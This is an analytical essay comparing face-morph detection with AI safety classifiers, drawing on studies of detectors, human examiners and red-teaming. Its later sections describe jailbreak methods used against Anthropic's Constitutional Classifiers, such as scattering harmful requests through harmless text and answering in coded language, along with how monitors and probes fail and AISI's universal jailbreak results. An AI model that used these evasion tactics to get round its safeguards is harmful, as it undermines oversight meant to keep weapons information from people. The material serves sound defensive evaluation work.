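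The networks that measure identity also don't learn the traces of particular programs, because their developers train them to recognise faces, not to find morphs. When Scherhag and colleagues tested the ArcFace detector on morphs that the program FaceFusion made from FRGCv2 photographs, its error rate was 6.2% after training on FaceFusion morphs and 6.7–7.1% after training on other programs' morphs. Changing the program had a far larger effect on the single-image detector PW-MAD. Printing and scanning also made almost no difference to the ArcFace detector, although they defeated most single-image detectors in NIST's 2020 test.

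Identity evidence is weakest when the person in front of the camera strongly resembles the morph. Di Domenico and colleagues measured this by testing three detectors on 6,000 morphs from FEI Morph. The people and morphing programs in this test were absent from training. One detector used only the passport photograph, one compared identities, and their own detector, ACIdA, combined both kinds of evidence.

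| Detector | Live photograph shows | Equal error rate | False alarms with 1% misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport photograph only | – | 12.5% | 48.0% |
| Identity comparison | Wanted person | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| Identity comparison | Accomplice | 11.2% | 46.5% |
| Both combined | Wanted person | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Both combined | Accomplice | 10.2% | 33.3% |

The live photograph cut the error rate by more than three-quarters when it showed the wanted person, but hardly at all when it showed the accomplice. Half of the test morphs contained 70% of the accomplice's face, so the accomplice looked like the passport photograph. Also checking for traces of blending helped most when the live photograph showed the accomplice.

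This limits the use of differential detection at the passport office, where the applicant is the accomplice. An office that takes its own photograph of the applicant would do better to print that photograph in the passport.

Close relatives cause the same difficulty at the gate. Ngan and Grother expect morphs of same-sex siblings or twins to be especially hard to detect, and NIST slides show that modern matchers mistake both twins and siblings for each other.

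Poor live photographs mostly explain the gap between the two columns in the first table. The ArcFace detector flagged some genuine FRGCv2 pairs in which the traveller wore headgear or had a strong expression. Its scores for these pairs were close to its scores for certain morphs, so a different threshold would not have separated them.

Ageing is harder to assess. The photographs in FERET and FRGCv2 span at most three years, while a passport can last ten. Scherhag and colleagues argue that attackers would normally use recent photographs, so large age gaps should occur mainly in genuine pairs. If so, ageing would cause more false alarms than misses, but their data can't show how many.

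Video could help with poor images. A gate camera can record a traveller walking towards it, and a detector could compare the passport photograph with several frames instead of one with a bad pose. Di Domenico and colleagues mention a detector designed for such "on-the-fly" captures, at different distances and camera resolutions. But extra frames of the same person wouldn't solve the problem of look-alikes.

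### New information or a better classifier?

The large gain in these experiments came more from giving the detector different information than from classifying the same information better. The comparison by Di Domenico's team is the most direct evidence, because the test morphs were the same and adding the live photograph cut the error rate from 12.5% to 2.8%. But the information had to be about something the attack couldn't do without. Texture detectors given the same trusted photograph gained little from it on realistic images.

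Using the same information better can also help a great deal. Replacing FaceNet with ArcFace cut the error rate on FRGCv2 by about three-quarters with no change in the photographs. *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* reports another large improvement, this time with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judging pairs of photographs. With a handwritten prompt, GPT-4o missed 70% of the morphs. With the best of 50 AI-written prompts, chosen on separate validation pairs, it missed 19% on the same test images. The new prompt raised no false alarms on the 40 genuine test pairs, so the improvement did not come from flagging everything.

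A developer should therefore first check whether the detector makes good use of the evidence it has. If it does and still fails on unfamiliar attacks, a new source of evidence is more promising than another classifier.

### Judging a response together with its request

Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic described in January 2026, allows a similar test for AI. The previous version used separate classifiers for the request and the response, and testers found two ways around them. Some scattered a harmful request through harmless material so that the request classifier did not flag it. Others got the model to answer in coded language, for example by calling chemical reagents food flavourings.

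A response about food flavourings looks harmless to a classifier that doesn't also receive the request that defined the term. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier. It scores the request, then repeatedly scores the response in the context of the request while the model is writing. This also helps against scattered requests, because the model often reassembles the pieces in its answer.

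The team compared the systems by paying outside testers, or red-teamers, to attack them. Each tester looked for one method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. AI models graded the answers, and an answer counted if its score was at least half that of an unguarded model's answer. The team called an attack high-risk if it succeeded on more than five questions.

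| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk attacks found | Per 100,000 queries | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

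The exchange classifier halved the rate of high-risk attacks, consistent with the lesson from morph detection. But it was also a larger model than the old response classifier, so some of the improvement may have come from its greater capability rather than the extra information.

The counts are also small. If the first two systems were equally easy to attack, a split at least as favourable as 13 and 2 would occur about one time in four. The three newer systems together had 8 high-risk attacks in 993,000 queries. If all queries were equally likely to succeed, a difference that large would arise by chance only about one time in twenty. The evidence for an improvement is therefore fairly good, but no single row is enough to establish it.

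### What an activation probe adds

A probe uses the protected model's activations as evidence about an exchange. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that probes and text classifiers each catch things the other misses, and that activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's final output.

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether probes and text classifiers complement each other. They used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attempts were not used in training, and set every system to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection. Combining two text classifiers of different sizes reduced successful attacks only modestly. Combining a probe with the larger text classifier reduced them much more, even though the probe was trained on the same data. The two text classifiers also ranked the exchanges more similarly than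 the probe and the text classifier did.

This is a cleaner test than the exchange classifier's because it compares adding a different kind of evidence with adding another classifier that reads the same text. But the team used the test data to choose how much weight to give each classifier, although equal weights did nearly as well for the probe combination. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the text classifiers did.

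The production system sends an exchange to the guard model, which is based on the small Anthropic model Claude Haiku 4.5, only if the probe's score passes a low threshold. The final score then gives the probe a weight of 55% and the guard model 45%. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because an alarm at this stage leads to a second check, not a refusal. But an attack that the probe scores below the threshold never reaches the guard model.

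Anthropic compares the 0.05% refusal rate from the month-long trial on production traffic with 0.38% for the original system, published in 2025. The comparison in the table is less flattering, because the exchange classifier and the two-stage system without a probe both had lower refusal rates, though they were measured over different periods. The probe's clearest benefit was that it greatly reduced compute with no sign of weaker protection.

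### Over 1,700 hours of attacks

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system. They found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to develop, but no method that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. Anthropic therefore reports that no one has yet discovered a universal jailbreak.

That conclusion depends on the eight-question criterion. The one high-risk attack must have extracted answers to six or seven of the eight questions, since it passed the high-risk threshold but failed the stricter test. That is still a serious failure of the defense. Elsewhere, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions, and this attack would meet that definition.

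The two-stage system without a probe also passed the eight-question test in the bounty programme, but expert testers outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The production system's result is likewise evidence about what its testers could do in the time they had.

### An AI system has no trusted photograph

The attacker's influence over the evidence is a serious objection to treating exchange classifiers and probes as the counterpart of differential detection. In differential detection, the authority takes the live photograph with its own camera, so the attacker can't edit it. In a conversation with an AI model, the attacker writes the request, which shapes both the response and the activations. A probe receives the same text after the model has processed it, in a form that may be easier to classify but contains no new facts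 about the world.

The live photograph is useful because the attacker doesn't control it and because it bears on something the attack needs, which is a passport that matches two people. The objection is correct that an exchange lacks the first property, but it does have the second, because a jailbreak needs a response that the attacker can turn into harmful instructions. If the request contains the key to a code, a classifier that reads both the request and the response has the key too. The attacker can use a more complicated code, but the model then has to follow it while still giving a correct answer, and some disguises have sharply reduced the model's accuracy.

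This makes an exchange better evidence than a response alone, but not trusted evidence. Anthropic suggests that activations are harder to manipulate. If that held against attackers who target the probe directly, using activations would bring the detector's evidence closer to trusted evidence. The tests above don't check this separately.

Account history comes closer to independent evidence, because an attacker can't rewrite past conversations while composing a new prompt. Cunningham and colleagues used it in a simple way when they counted red-teaming queries. To exclude people who were using the programme for other purposes, they counted only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifiers, a hundred times the production system's ordinary refusal rate. An honest user who sent 1,000 queries would expect at most one refusal at the ordinary rate, and would need more than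 50 to be included.

But one honest user can set off many false alarms. A virologist who asks similar legitimate questions every day may trigger the same classifier every time and look like a persistent attacker. A real attacker can open a new account, buy an old one or build up a harmless record before starting. The team used the 5% rule to count attempts and did not measure how many attackers or honest users it would misclassify.

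Verified identity would make it harder to start again with a clean account, and could help a developer tell the virologist from someone pretending to be one. But it is evidence about the person, not the request. Face morphing shows the limit of such evidence, because the accomplice who applies for the passport has a real identity and no criminal record. Similarly, a verified user could pass answers to somebody else or lose control of an account.

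A proper test would follow the design used for morph detectors. Researchers would run one safety classifier on the same attacks and legitimate conversations, with and without account history and then with and without verified identity, while holding the false alarm rate fixed. They would need to include new accounts, stolen accounts and specialists with unusual but legitimate histories, because the added evidence is most likely to mislead the classifier in those cases.

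## Experiments with human examiners

Human officials still do most identity checks where security matters, according to *The super-recogniser advantage extends to the detection of digitally manipulated faces* (Davis, Robertson and colleagues, 2025). Even where an authority has a morph detector, people review its alarms. Psychologists and biometrics researchers have therefore tested how well people spot morphs, and whether training or careful recruitment helps.

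### Why strangers' faces are hard to match

People easily recognise a friend in very different photographs, but they often make mistakes when comparing two photographs of a stranger. Someone who knows a face also knows how it varies. An examiner who doesn't know the face can't easily tell whether two photographs differ because of the lighting, a few years of ageing or because they show different people.

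Earlier research reviewed in *Fraudulent ID using face morphs* (Robertson, Kramer and Burton, 2017) found that comparing a photograph with a live person is just as hard. In one of those studies, working passport officers were no better at matching faces than untrained students.

Morphing attacks exploit people's difficulty with unfamiliar faces. Ngan and Grother point out that people notice both faces in a morph of two people they know, but a morph of two strangers looks like another stranger.

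### Warning people about morphs

Robertson and colleagues asked 28 students to act as passport officers. Each student compared 49 passport photos with photographs of travellers and decided whether each pair showed the same person. Nobody told the students that 35 of the passport photos were morphs. The students accepted 68% of the morphs that blended the traveller's face equally with another person's, compared with 8% of the photos that showed only another person.

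A second group of 42 students got a short explanation of morphing, some examples and a tip to look for the ghostly outline of another face. They could also answer "morph". They accepted only 21% of the equal blends as matches. Their error rates on unmorphed photos stayed low, so they weren't just rejecting more photos of every kind.

Biometric Update reported a much smaller effect in its coverage of a talk by Robertson in May 2026. It wrote that untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of equal blends, and that telling them about morphs improved this by only 10 percent. The first figure matches the 2017 paper, but the second doesn't, since acceptance in that paper fell from 68% to 21%, a drop of 47 percentage points.

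The talk may have covered newer results, or someone may have confused acceptances with rejections. Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022) make this mistake in *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* when they summarise the 2017 study. The unwarned students rejected 32% of equal blends, 11 points above 21%. The original paper's figures are the ones to use for that experiment.

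### Practice helps with obvious flaws

*Detecting morphed passport photos* (Robertson, Mungall and colleagues, 2018) tested whether practice helps people more than a warning alone. Eighty participants viewed sets of ten photographs, half of them morphs, and were asked which ones looked digitally manipulated. They found 48% of the morphs. Everyone then read some tips. Half the participants also practised on 20 pairs of photographs and saw the right answer after each, while the others did an unrelated task.

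Both groups improved greatly. The researchers measured performance with *d′*, which shows how well someone separates morphs from genuine photographs. A *d′* of 0 means guessing, and 2.5 corresponds to about 89% correct for someone who doesn't favour either answer. On equal blends, *d′* rose from 0.56 to 2.69 with practice and from 0.96 to 2.32 with tips alone. The practice group gained more, partly because it started lower.

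These morphs had visible flaws, including the ghostly outlines that the tips described. In 2019, Kramer, Mireku and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Face morphing attacks* with morphs they had retouched to remove such flaws. They also wrote new tips about smooth skin and irregular hair. Neither the tips nor the practice improved their 80 participants' performance. During practice, participants picked the morph out of a pair 51% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, compared with 89% in the earlier study.

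Kramer and colleagues then showed single photographs to 40 more people. Those who had read the tips were right 57.1% of the time, compared with 53.7% for those who hadn't. The difference was not statistically significant, though with 20 people in each group the experiment could have missed a small benefit. People who learn to look for one kind of flaw seem to share the weakness of a detector trained on one morphing program.

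### What professional experience adds

Godage and colleagues ran the largest test of professionals, recruiting border guards, passport staff and forensic examiners from more than 40 countries. In one test, 469 professionals judged 400 pairs of photographs, each a suspect photograph beside a trusted one. In another, 410 judged 180 single photographs. A group of 103 students took only the pairs test.

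| Occupation | Average score, pairs | Average score, single photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Face comparison experts | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| Document examiners, second line | 68.6% | 62.6% |
| Document examiners, third line | 65.7% | 61.5% |
| Passport and visa case handlers | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| ID experts | 63.1% | 57.2% |
| Document examiners, first line | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Students | 56.9% | – |

The table leaves out border guards because their published scores are identical to those of "other" staff in both tests and don't fit the overall averages. At least one of the two groups' scores is probably wrong.

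The scores are also hard to interpret. They appear to be the percentage of all answers that were correct, although the paper defines accuracy as the average of the separate accuracy rates for morphs and genuine photographs. In the pairs test, 384 of the 400 pairs contained a morph, so someone who always answered "morph" would score 96%. On single photographs, two-thirds of which were morphs, the same person would score 67%, above the professionals' average of 59.0%. Face comparison experts may have scored higher partly because they were more willing to answer "morph".

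On single digital photographs, the professionals caught 61% of morphs and wrongly flagged 45% of genuine photographs. When the photographs had been printed and scanned, they caught 68% of morphs but wrongly flagged 60% of genuine photographs, so scanning made them more suspicious without making them more accurate.

With a trusted photograph for comparison, the professionals missed 35–39% of morphs. Retouching the morphs made almost no difference to this rate, perhaps because the professionals were already overlooking the flaws that retouching removes. On the same collection, the detector that subtracts identity vectors missed no morphs and flagged 4–6% of genuine photographs. Algorithms had a smaller advantage on single photographs. One missed 30% of digital morphs and flagged 30% of genuine photographs, while another flagged 77%.

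On pairs, professionals with more than five years of training in face comparison averaged 62.5%, about the same as those with none (62.8%). But Godage and colleagues knew of no comprehensive training programme for spotting morphs, so this result concerns general training in face comparison. They also describe a 2021 study in which 14 people who were very familiar with morphs correctly classified 97% of single photographs, compared with 79% for 42 inexperienced people. Experience with morphs may therefore help, but 14 people are too few to show how much.

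Professionals' average score on pairs rose from 57.5% in the first hundred pairs to 69.5% in the last hundred. Løvåsdal, an adviser at Norway's National Police Directorate, told Norwegian SciTech News (*Super-recognizers*, 2025) that people had improved simply by taking part. But the test showed participants their scores as they went along, and 96% of the pairs contained a morph, so they could have raised their scores just by answering "morph" more often. The researchers found no similar improvement on single photographs.

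### Choosing people with natural ability

Some people are much better at spotting morphs than others. In the 2017 study by Robertson and colleagues, individual students in the warned group identified between 14% and 100% of the equal blends, though each judged only seven, so luck probably widened the range. Students who were better at noticing that two ordinary photographs showed different people also tended to spot more morphs (a correlation of 0.36). Skill at recognising that two photographs showed the same person was not correlated with spotting morphs (0.006). An office recruiting people to spot morphs should therefore test how well applicants tell similar faces apart.

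About 2% of people are super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at remembering and comparing faces. *Does the 'super recogniser' advantage extend to the detection of digitally manipulated faces?* (Busch, Davis and colleagues, 2024) compared 89 of them with 92 people of typical ability. Participants saw a trusted photograph beside a suspect one that might be a morph, a retouched photograph or a face swap. The super-recognisers did better in two tests, one with half the suspect photographs manipulated and the other with a quarter. Busch told Norwegian SciTech News that they were also better at recognising genuine photographs, so they weren't just more suspicious.

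In the full study, published in 2025, Davis and colleagues found that the super-recognisers' advantage did not come from taking longer. Face-recognition ability, self-rated skill and response times together explained just over 20% of the variation in how well people detected manipulated images, so most of it came from other factors, including chance.

Ibsen, Nichols and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Face Image Manipulation Detection*, analysed the same two tests with 787 participants. Scores on the two tests correlated only moderately, at about 0.33, but the top 5% on the first test scored more than 8.5 percentage points above the average on the second. Choosing people by their test results worked better than choosing them by how good they thought they were.

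Super-recognisers have a smaller advantage with faces generated entirely by AI. ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) describes a test of 125 people, 36 of them super-recognisers. The super-recognisers got 57.3% right and the others 50.7%, according to BBC Science Focus' *Even experts can't tell if these faces are AI-generated or not*. Unlike morphs, these faces don't contain a second real person, so skill at comparing identities may be less useful.

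For well-made morphs, selecting examiners who are good with faces looks more promising than giving examiners short training. The super-recognisers had an advantage on images that researchers had chosen for lacking obvious flaws, whereas tips and practice did not help people detect retouched morphs. But none of these studies compared selection and training on the same morphs.

An office could also use both. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, found that training helped super-recognisers and other people by similar amounts, though again with fully AI-generated faces. Løvåsdal would like super-recognisers to act as mentors and help improve training for other staff. She also warns that the best morphs are almost impossible for people or current algorithms to detect.

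### When morphs are rare

People tend to miss things more often when those things are rare. *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching* traces this finding to experiments on airport baggage X-rays. When dangerous items were rare, people wanted stronger evidence before reporting one. They caught fewer dangerous items but also raised fewer false alarms, like a detector when an office raises its threshold. Several studies found a similar effect when people compared faces, but others found none.

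Ibsen's data provide a limited test of whether people miss more manipulated photographs when these are rarer. The published results imply the opposite, that people missed 26% of manipulated photographs when half were manipulated but only 15% when a quarter were. False alarms barely changed, at 43% and 41%. However, the two tests used different images and different mixtures of morphs, retouching and face swaps, so the second set may have been easier to judge.

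A rate of one in four isn't low either. Morphs made up 71% of the passport photos in Robertson's 2017 study, half the images in the 2018 study and 96% of the pairs in Godage's. None of these experiments can show how well an examiner would spot a morph after months of seeing only genuine photographs. If the baggage results apply to morphs, examiners at work would miss more morphs than these experiments suggest.

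A better test would use the same morphs throughout and change only the number of genuine photographs mixed in with them. It would need long sessions, because an examiner who sees one morph in a thousand photographs provides very little data on how often morphs are missed.

### Checking an alarm or noticing a miss

An examiner checking an alarm already knows that a particular photograph may be a morph, but one handling routine applications has to become suspicious unprompted. A live experiment by Kramer and colleagues shows how different these jobs can be.

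Forty-seven students approached 1,410 people on a university campus. Each student held up an ID-sized photo and asked, "Is the image a photo of me?" Each person saw only one photo, which showed the student, a similar-looking person or a morph that blended the two equally. People accepted 83% of the genuine photos, 16% of the look-alikes and 49% of the morphs.

The students then asked whether there was any reason not to accept the photo as ID. Of the 470 people who had seen a morph, 15 mentioned something like computer editing and another 14 said that the face looked odd. After people had read a sheet of tips, the students asked them directly whether the photo was a morph. Of those with a morph, 64% said yes, but so did 36% of those with a genuine photo.

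Busch's tests resemble checking an alarm, because participants were told that a system had flagged each suspect photograph. Ibsen and colleagues used the results to simulate a system in which people help an algorithm with difficult cases. The human answer counted only when the algorithm's score pointed to "manipulated" with low confidence, and the system then averaged the human and algorithm scores. Ibsen's team chose the range of scores that counted as low confidence so that it would cover about 20% of photographs. The error rates below follow from their published results.

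| | Missed, half manipulated | False alarms, half manipulated | Missed, a quarter manipulated | False alarms, a quarter manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 10% | 40% | 27% | 24% |
| With human help on uncertain cases | 17% | 25% | 29% | 17% |

Human help raised overall accuracy from 75% to 79–80%, but only by reducing false alarms. Misses increased in both tests because the design let people clear correct alarms by mistake but not flag photographs that the algorithm had passed. An office that wants people to catch the algorithm's misses has to show them some of the photographs it passes.

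### Reviewers of AI conversations

Reviewers of AI conversations can have the same two jobs, checking conversations that a safety classifier has flagged or reading unflagged ones for attacks it missed. Anthropic's trial system flagged 0.05% of queries, which leaves about 2,000 unflagged queries for every flagged one. Reviewers can read only a sample of the unflagged queries, but they couldn't estimate the classifier's miss rate from flagged conversations alone.

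The face experiments can't show how accurate people who review AI transcripts are. Whether an image is a morph has a definite answer, because its maker knows which photographs went into it, whereas whether a conversation is harmful is often a matter of judgement. A transcript of an AI agent at work may also contain hundreds of steps, only one of which matters.

Reviewers need their own tests. Several people could label the same transcripts independently, which would show how far they agree on what counts as harmful, but not whether they are right. To measure accuracy, testers could give reviewers a mix of attacks written by red-teamers and legitimate work whose purpose the testers had verified. They could then vary the daily workload and the share of attacks separately, since reviewers may miss more attacks when they are tired or have stopped expecting them.

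Testers should plant known attacks among both flagged and unflagged conversations and report the results separately. For flagged conversations, they should report the share of real attacks that reviewers clear and the share of false alarms that reviewers dismiss. For unflagged conversations, they should report the share of missed attacks that reviewers find without being told where to look.

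## Tests against attackers who adapt to the detector

Planting known attacks among ordinary cases shows how often people and detectors miss those attacks. An adaptive attacker, however, knows about the detector or can query it, and changes the attack in response. Morph researchers have spent twelve years inventing new morphs and training detectors on them, but they have rarely tested detectors against adaptive attackers. AI developers and government testers have run such tests much more often.

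### From landmarks to diffusion models

The oldest programs make landmark morphs. They find matching points on two faces, such as the corners of the eyes, move them to intermediate positions and blend the pixels. These morphs fool matchers well. In two of the sets that Ferrara and Franco tested, commercial matchers accepted more than 90% of them on average. But the morphs have visible flaws. *StableMorph* (Kabbani, Raja and colleagues, 2025) lists shadows around the hair, nostrils and pupils. Programs that blend only the face avoid the shadows around the hair, but forensic tools can detect the replaced pixels.

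Researchers next turned to generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. A GAN can generate a new face that resembles both people, without the double edges that blending leaves. But Kabbani and colleagues describe existing GAN morphs as washed out or grainy, and many detectors use poor image quality as a clue. Most GAN methods also produce a tight crop of the face, while a passport photo must show the whole head.

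Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. *DiM* (2024), from Clarkson University, reports that its diffusion morphs outperform earlier GAN morphs. Slides from CITeR, a research centre for identification technology, give an MMPMR of 100% for morphs that Clarkson presented at a 2024 conference, though only on the data studied. *DCMorph* (Chettaoui, Caldeira and colleagues, April 2026) and *MorphUNet* (Rizwan, Atito and colleagues, July 2026) describe newer diffusion methods. Some of the *DCMorph* team also developed the detectors MADation and R-FLoRA.

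Newer morphs have not always been harder to detect. The table gives equal error rates for one detector, Inception-MAD, from a comparison by Paulo and colleagues.

| Morphing program | Type | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| FaceMorpher | Landmark | 0.0% |
| OpenCV | Landmark | 7.5% |
| WebMorph | Landmark | 18.0% |
| MIPGAN-I | GAN | 10.9% |
| MIPGAN-II | GAN | 16.2% |
| MorDIFF | Diffusion | 5.3% |

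WebMorph, a landmark-based program, produced the morphs that were hardest to detect, both for Paulo and colleagues' detector and for the others in the comparison. In their detector's representation of the images, the diffusion morphs formed a compact group well away from the genuine photographs, so a new kind of morph can leave new traces that are easy to find.

But MorDIFF dates from 2023, and later diffusion methods may leave fewer traces. NIST's sealed tests now include two diffusion methods, but Biometric Update's account of Mei Ngan's May 2026 talk gives no separate miss rates for them.

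### Sharper pictures

StableMorph, from November 2025, adapts a public image generator to two people and produces a full head-and-shoulders portrait. Kabbani and colleagues compared it with five older methods, using 1,222 pairs of similar-looking people from one collection and 2,500 from another. They measured Morphing Attack Potential with four matchers and three attempts per person. StableMorph was about as potent as the older methods. It did slightly worse on the first collection, but its morphs were much more likely to fool several matchers on the second.

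The larger change was in image quality. The table gives average scores on the first collection, FRLL, where higher is better.

| Images | Sharpness | Overall face image quality |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine photographs | 95.7 | 56.6 |
| FaceMorpher (landmark) | 19.7 | 61.0 |
| MIPGAN-I (GAN) | 58.4 | 43.6 |
| MorDIFF (diffusion) | 75.3 | 71.3 |
| StableMorph (diffusion) | 96.5 | 85.4 |

Image quality matters because online passport applications increasingly include an automatic quality check, which can reject a blurry morph without recognising it as a morph. The paper overstates StableMorph's lead. It describes StableMorph as best on every measure, except for one measure on one collection, but its table ranks StableMorph second in five of twelve comparisons, usually behind MorDIFF.

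Kabbani and colleagues also conclude that these morphs are harder for people and automated systems to detect, but they ran no morph detector and recruited no examiners to test this. Sharp images would defeat a detector that relies on blur, but they may contain other traces of the generator. A detector might even flag images whose quality scores are far above those of ordinary photographs.

Kiran Raja, one of the paper's authors, spoke at the same workshop as Ngan. Biometric Update reported that diffusion morphs are the hardest kind to detect, "reaching up to 99.8 percent" when Raja tested them. The article doesn't specify what the percentage measures. It could be a miss rate, meaning that detectors let through almost every diffusion morph, or a success rate against matchers, which has nothing to do with detectors. A success rate seems more likely, because *StableMorph* measured success against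 matchers and Clarkson's morphs reached 100% on a similar measure. But the article's wording about detection suggests a miss rate, so the figure can't be reliably quoted as either without details of the test. Paulo's results also show that diffusion morphs aren't the hardest kind for every detector.

### A new method or a response to the detector

If a detector fails on StableMorph, it fails on a new type of attack, but StableMorph's developers were trying to make better pictures, not to beat that detector. An attacker who targets a known detector uses information about it, such as its scores, to find what it misses. A detector could do well on every published morphing program and still fail badly against an attacker who had practised on a copy of that detector.

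Morph research has done little to test attackers who adapt to the detector. Neither the morphs NIST makes with secret methods nor those from morphing programs left out of training change in response to a detector's output. Researchers have optimised morphs against matchers, as Kelly and colleagues did with their worst-case morphs, but a matcher measures how alike two faces are, while a detector looks for signs that faces were mixed. GAN training does pit an image generator against a second network, but that network learns to recognise generated images, not morphs.

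A proper test would let skilled morph-makers query a detector and revise their morphs in response. The morphs would still have to match both people and pass a human examiner, or the makers could beat the detector with images that are useless as attacks. The number of queries allowed should also depend on the threat. A passport applicant can't submit hundreds of photographs without attracting attention, but someone who obtains the same commercial detector can test as many as they like.

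Some tests of AI monitors also leave out attackers who adapt. Alfano and colleagues tested their probe for Reflection AI's model by replaying recorded attacks, which couldn't change after being blocked. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for Gemini do not greatly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. When Xin and colleagues let one jailbreak method keep revising until it got past a classifier, the method's success rate tripled.

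### Retraining, and what detectors forget

In NIST's tests, single-image detectors did far better on morphs from programs whose output they had trained on, so adding examples of a new method to the training data could help a great deal. Raja recommends including diffusion morphs.

But the developer needs those examples first, and a realistic set takes work to build. CITeR's slides describe how Clarkson researchers printed and scanned morphs from six methods, producing a set of 31,786 morphs and 7,686 genuine images. Retraining can't help with a method that no developer has found yet, and passports with such morphs may already be in use by the time somebody finds it.

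Retraining can also make a detector worse at catching older morphs. Guido Borghi, of the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, told the workshop that detectors which keep learning from new data are prone to catastrophic forgetting. Training a neural network only on new morphs changes the weights that store what it learned earlier, with nothing to preserve its performance on old morphs. If an update raised a detector's catch rate on diffusion morphs from 40% to 95% but lowered it on landmark morphs from 95% to 60%, attackers could go back to free landmark software.

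Keeping old images and mixing them into each round of training could reduce forgetting, but photographs of faces are personal data, and privacy rules may not allow an authority to keep or share them. Borghi proposed distributed training, in which each site trains the detector on its new data, deletes the data and shares only the updated model. Biometric Update's report gives no error rates, so it is unclear how much detectors forget or how well distributed training prevents it.

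A developer can at least check for forgetting by rerunning every old attack after each update. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, describes testing the model against jailbreaks from previous testing periods. It also describes new rounds of automated attacks, which are necessary because passing the old tests shows only that the model still resists the old attacks.

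### The first Constitutional Classifiers

In an early large test of adaptive attacks on a safety classifier, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by two classifiers, one for requests and one for responses (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak.

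No participant got all ten answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the best participant got six. They estimated from usage logs that participants had spent about 4,720 hours on the task (range 3,242 to 7,417).

If every hour had the same chance of success, 4,720 hours without a success would mean that the success rate is unlikely to be above one per 1,600 hours. But an expert is more likely to succeed in an hour than a beginner, and people improve as they learn from failed attempts. The figure is therefore a rough guide to what this group could do, and it doesn't show how long the system would hold against a specialist team.

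One report looked at first like a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the response. A test on a fixed set of labelled prompts would not have found the fault, because the classifier's decision was correct.

The system that withstood these attacks also refused far too many legitimate requests. Sharma and colleagues then built improved classifiers for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, these classifiers blocked over 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. Only the earlier system faced the thousands of hours of human attacks, so the paper doesn't show that one system could both withstand them and keep refusals low. Anthropic's later version, Constitutional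 Classifiers++, went through human testing as a production system.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attacks the safeguards of leading models with the developers' cooperation. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. These attacks reliably extracted forbidden information that was about as accurate as what a similar model would give with no safeguards.

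The report also compares two leading systems released six months apart. Testers needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and over 7 hours in the second, which is the source of the widely quoted 40-fold increase. They found and applied an already public attack on the first system but had to develop a new one for the second, so the 10 minutes leave out the time somebody else had spent inventing the attack. The 10-minute figure is still a fair measure of the first system's weakness, because a real attacker could have used the same public work.

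The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the press release that accompanied the findings, describes the change as "between model generations". That wording implies a general trend, but the comparison covers only two systems. Chance could also explain more of the difference than readers may assume. If successes come at random at a constant rate, two equally strong systems would differ 40-fold or more about one time in twenty.

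Other results from AISI support the view that some safeguards have improved, but very unevenly. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, the head of AISI's red team, one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, not to smarter models. AISI has some evidence for this. In a chart much like NIST's comparison of matchers, AISI plotted models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, against their resistance to attacks from a public competition. More capable models were at most slightly harder to attack, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. This evidence is incomplete because the chart doesn't adjust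 for how often each model refuses legitimate requests.

### Results from 2026

The published figures for 2026 are mostly about cybersecurity. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gave a figure of about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot in May. OpenAI updated its safeguards afterwards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

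OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. The attacks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

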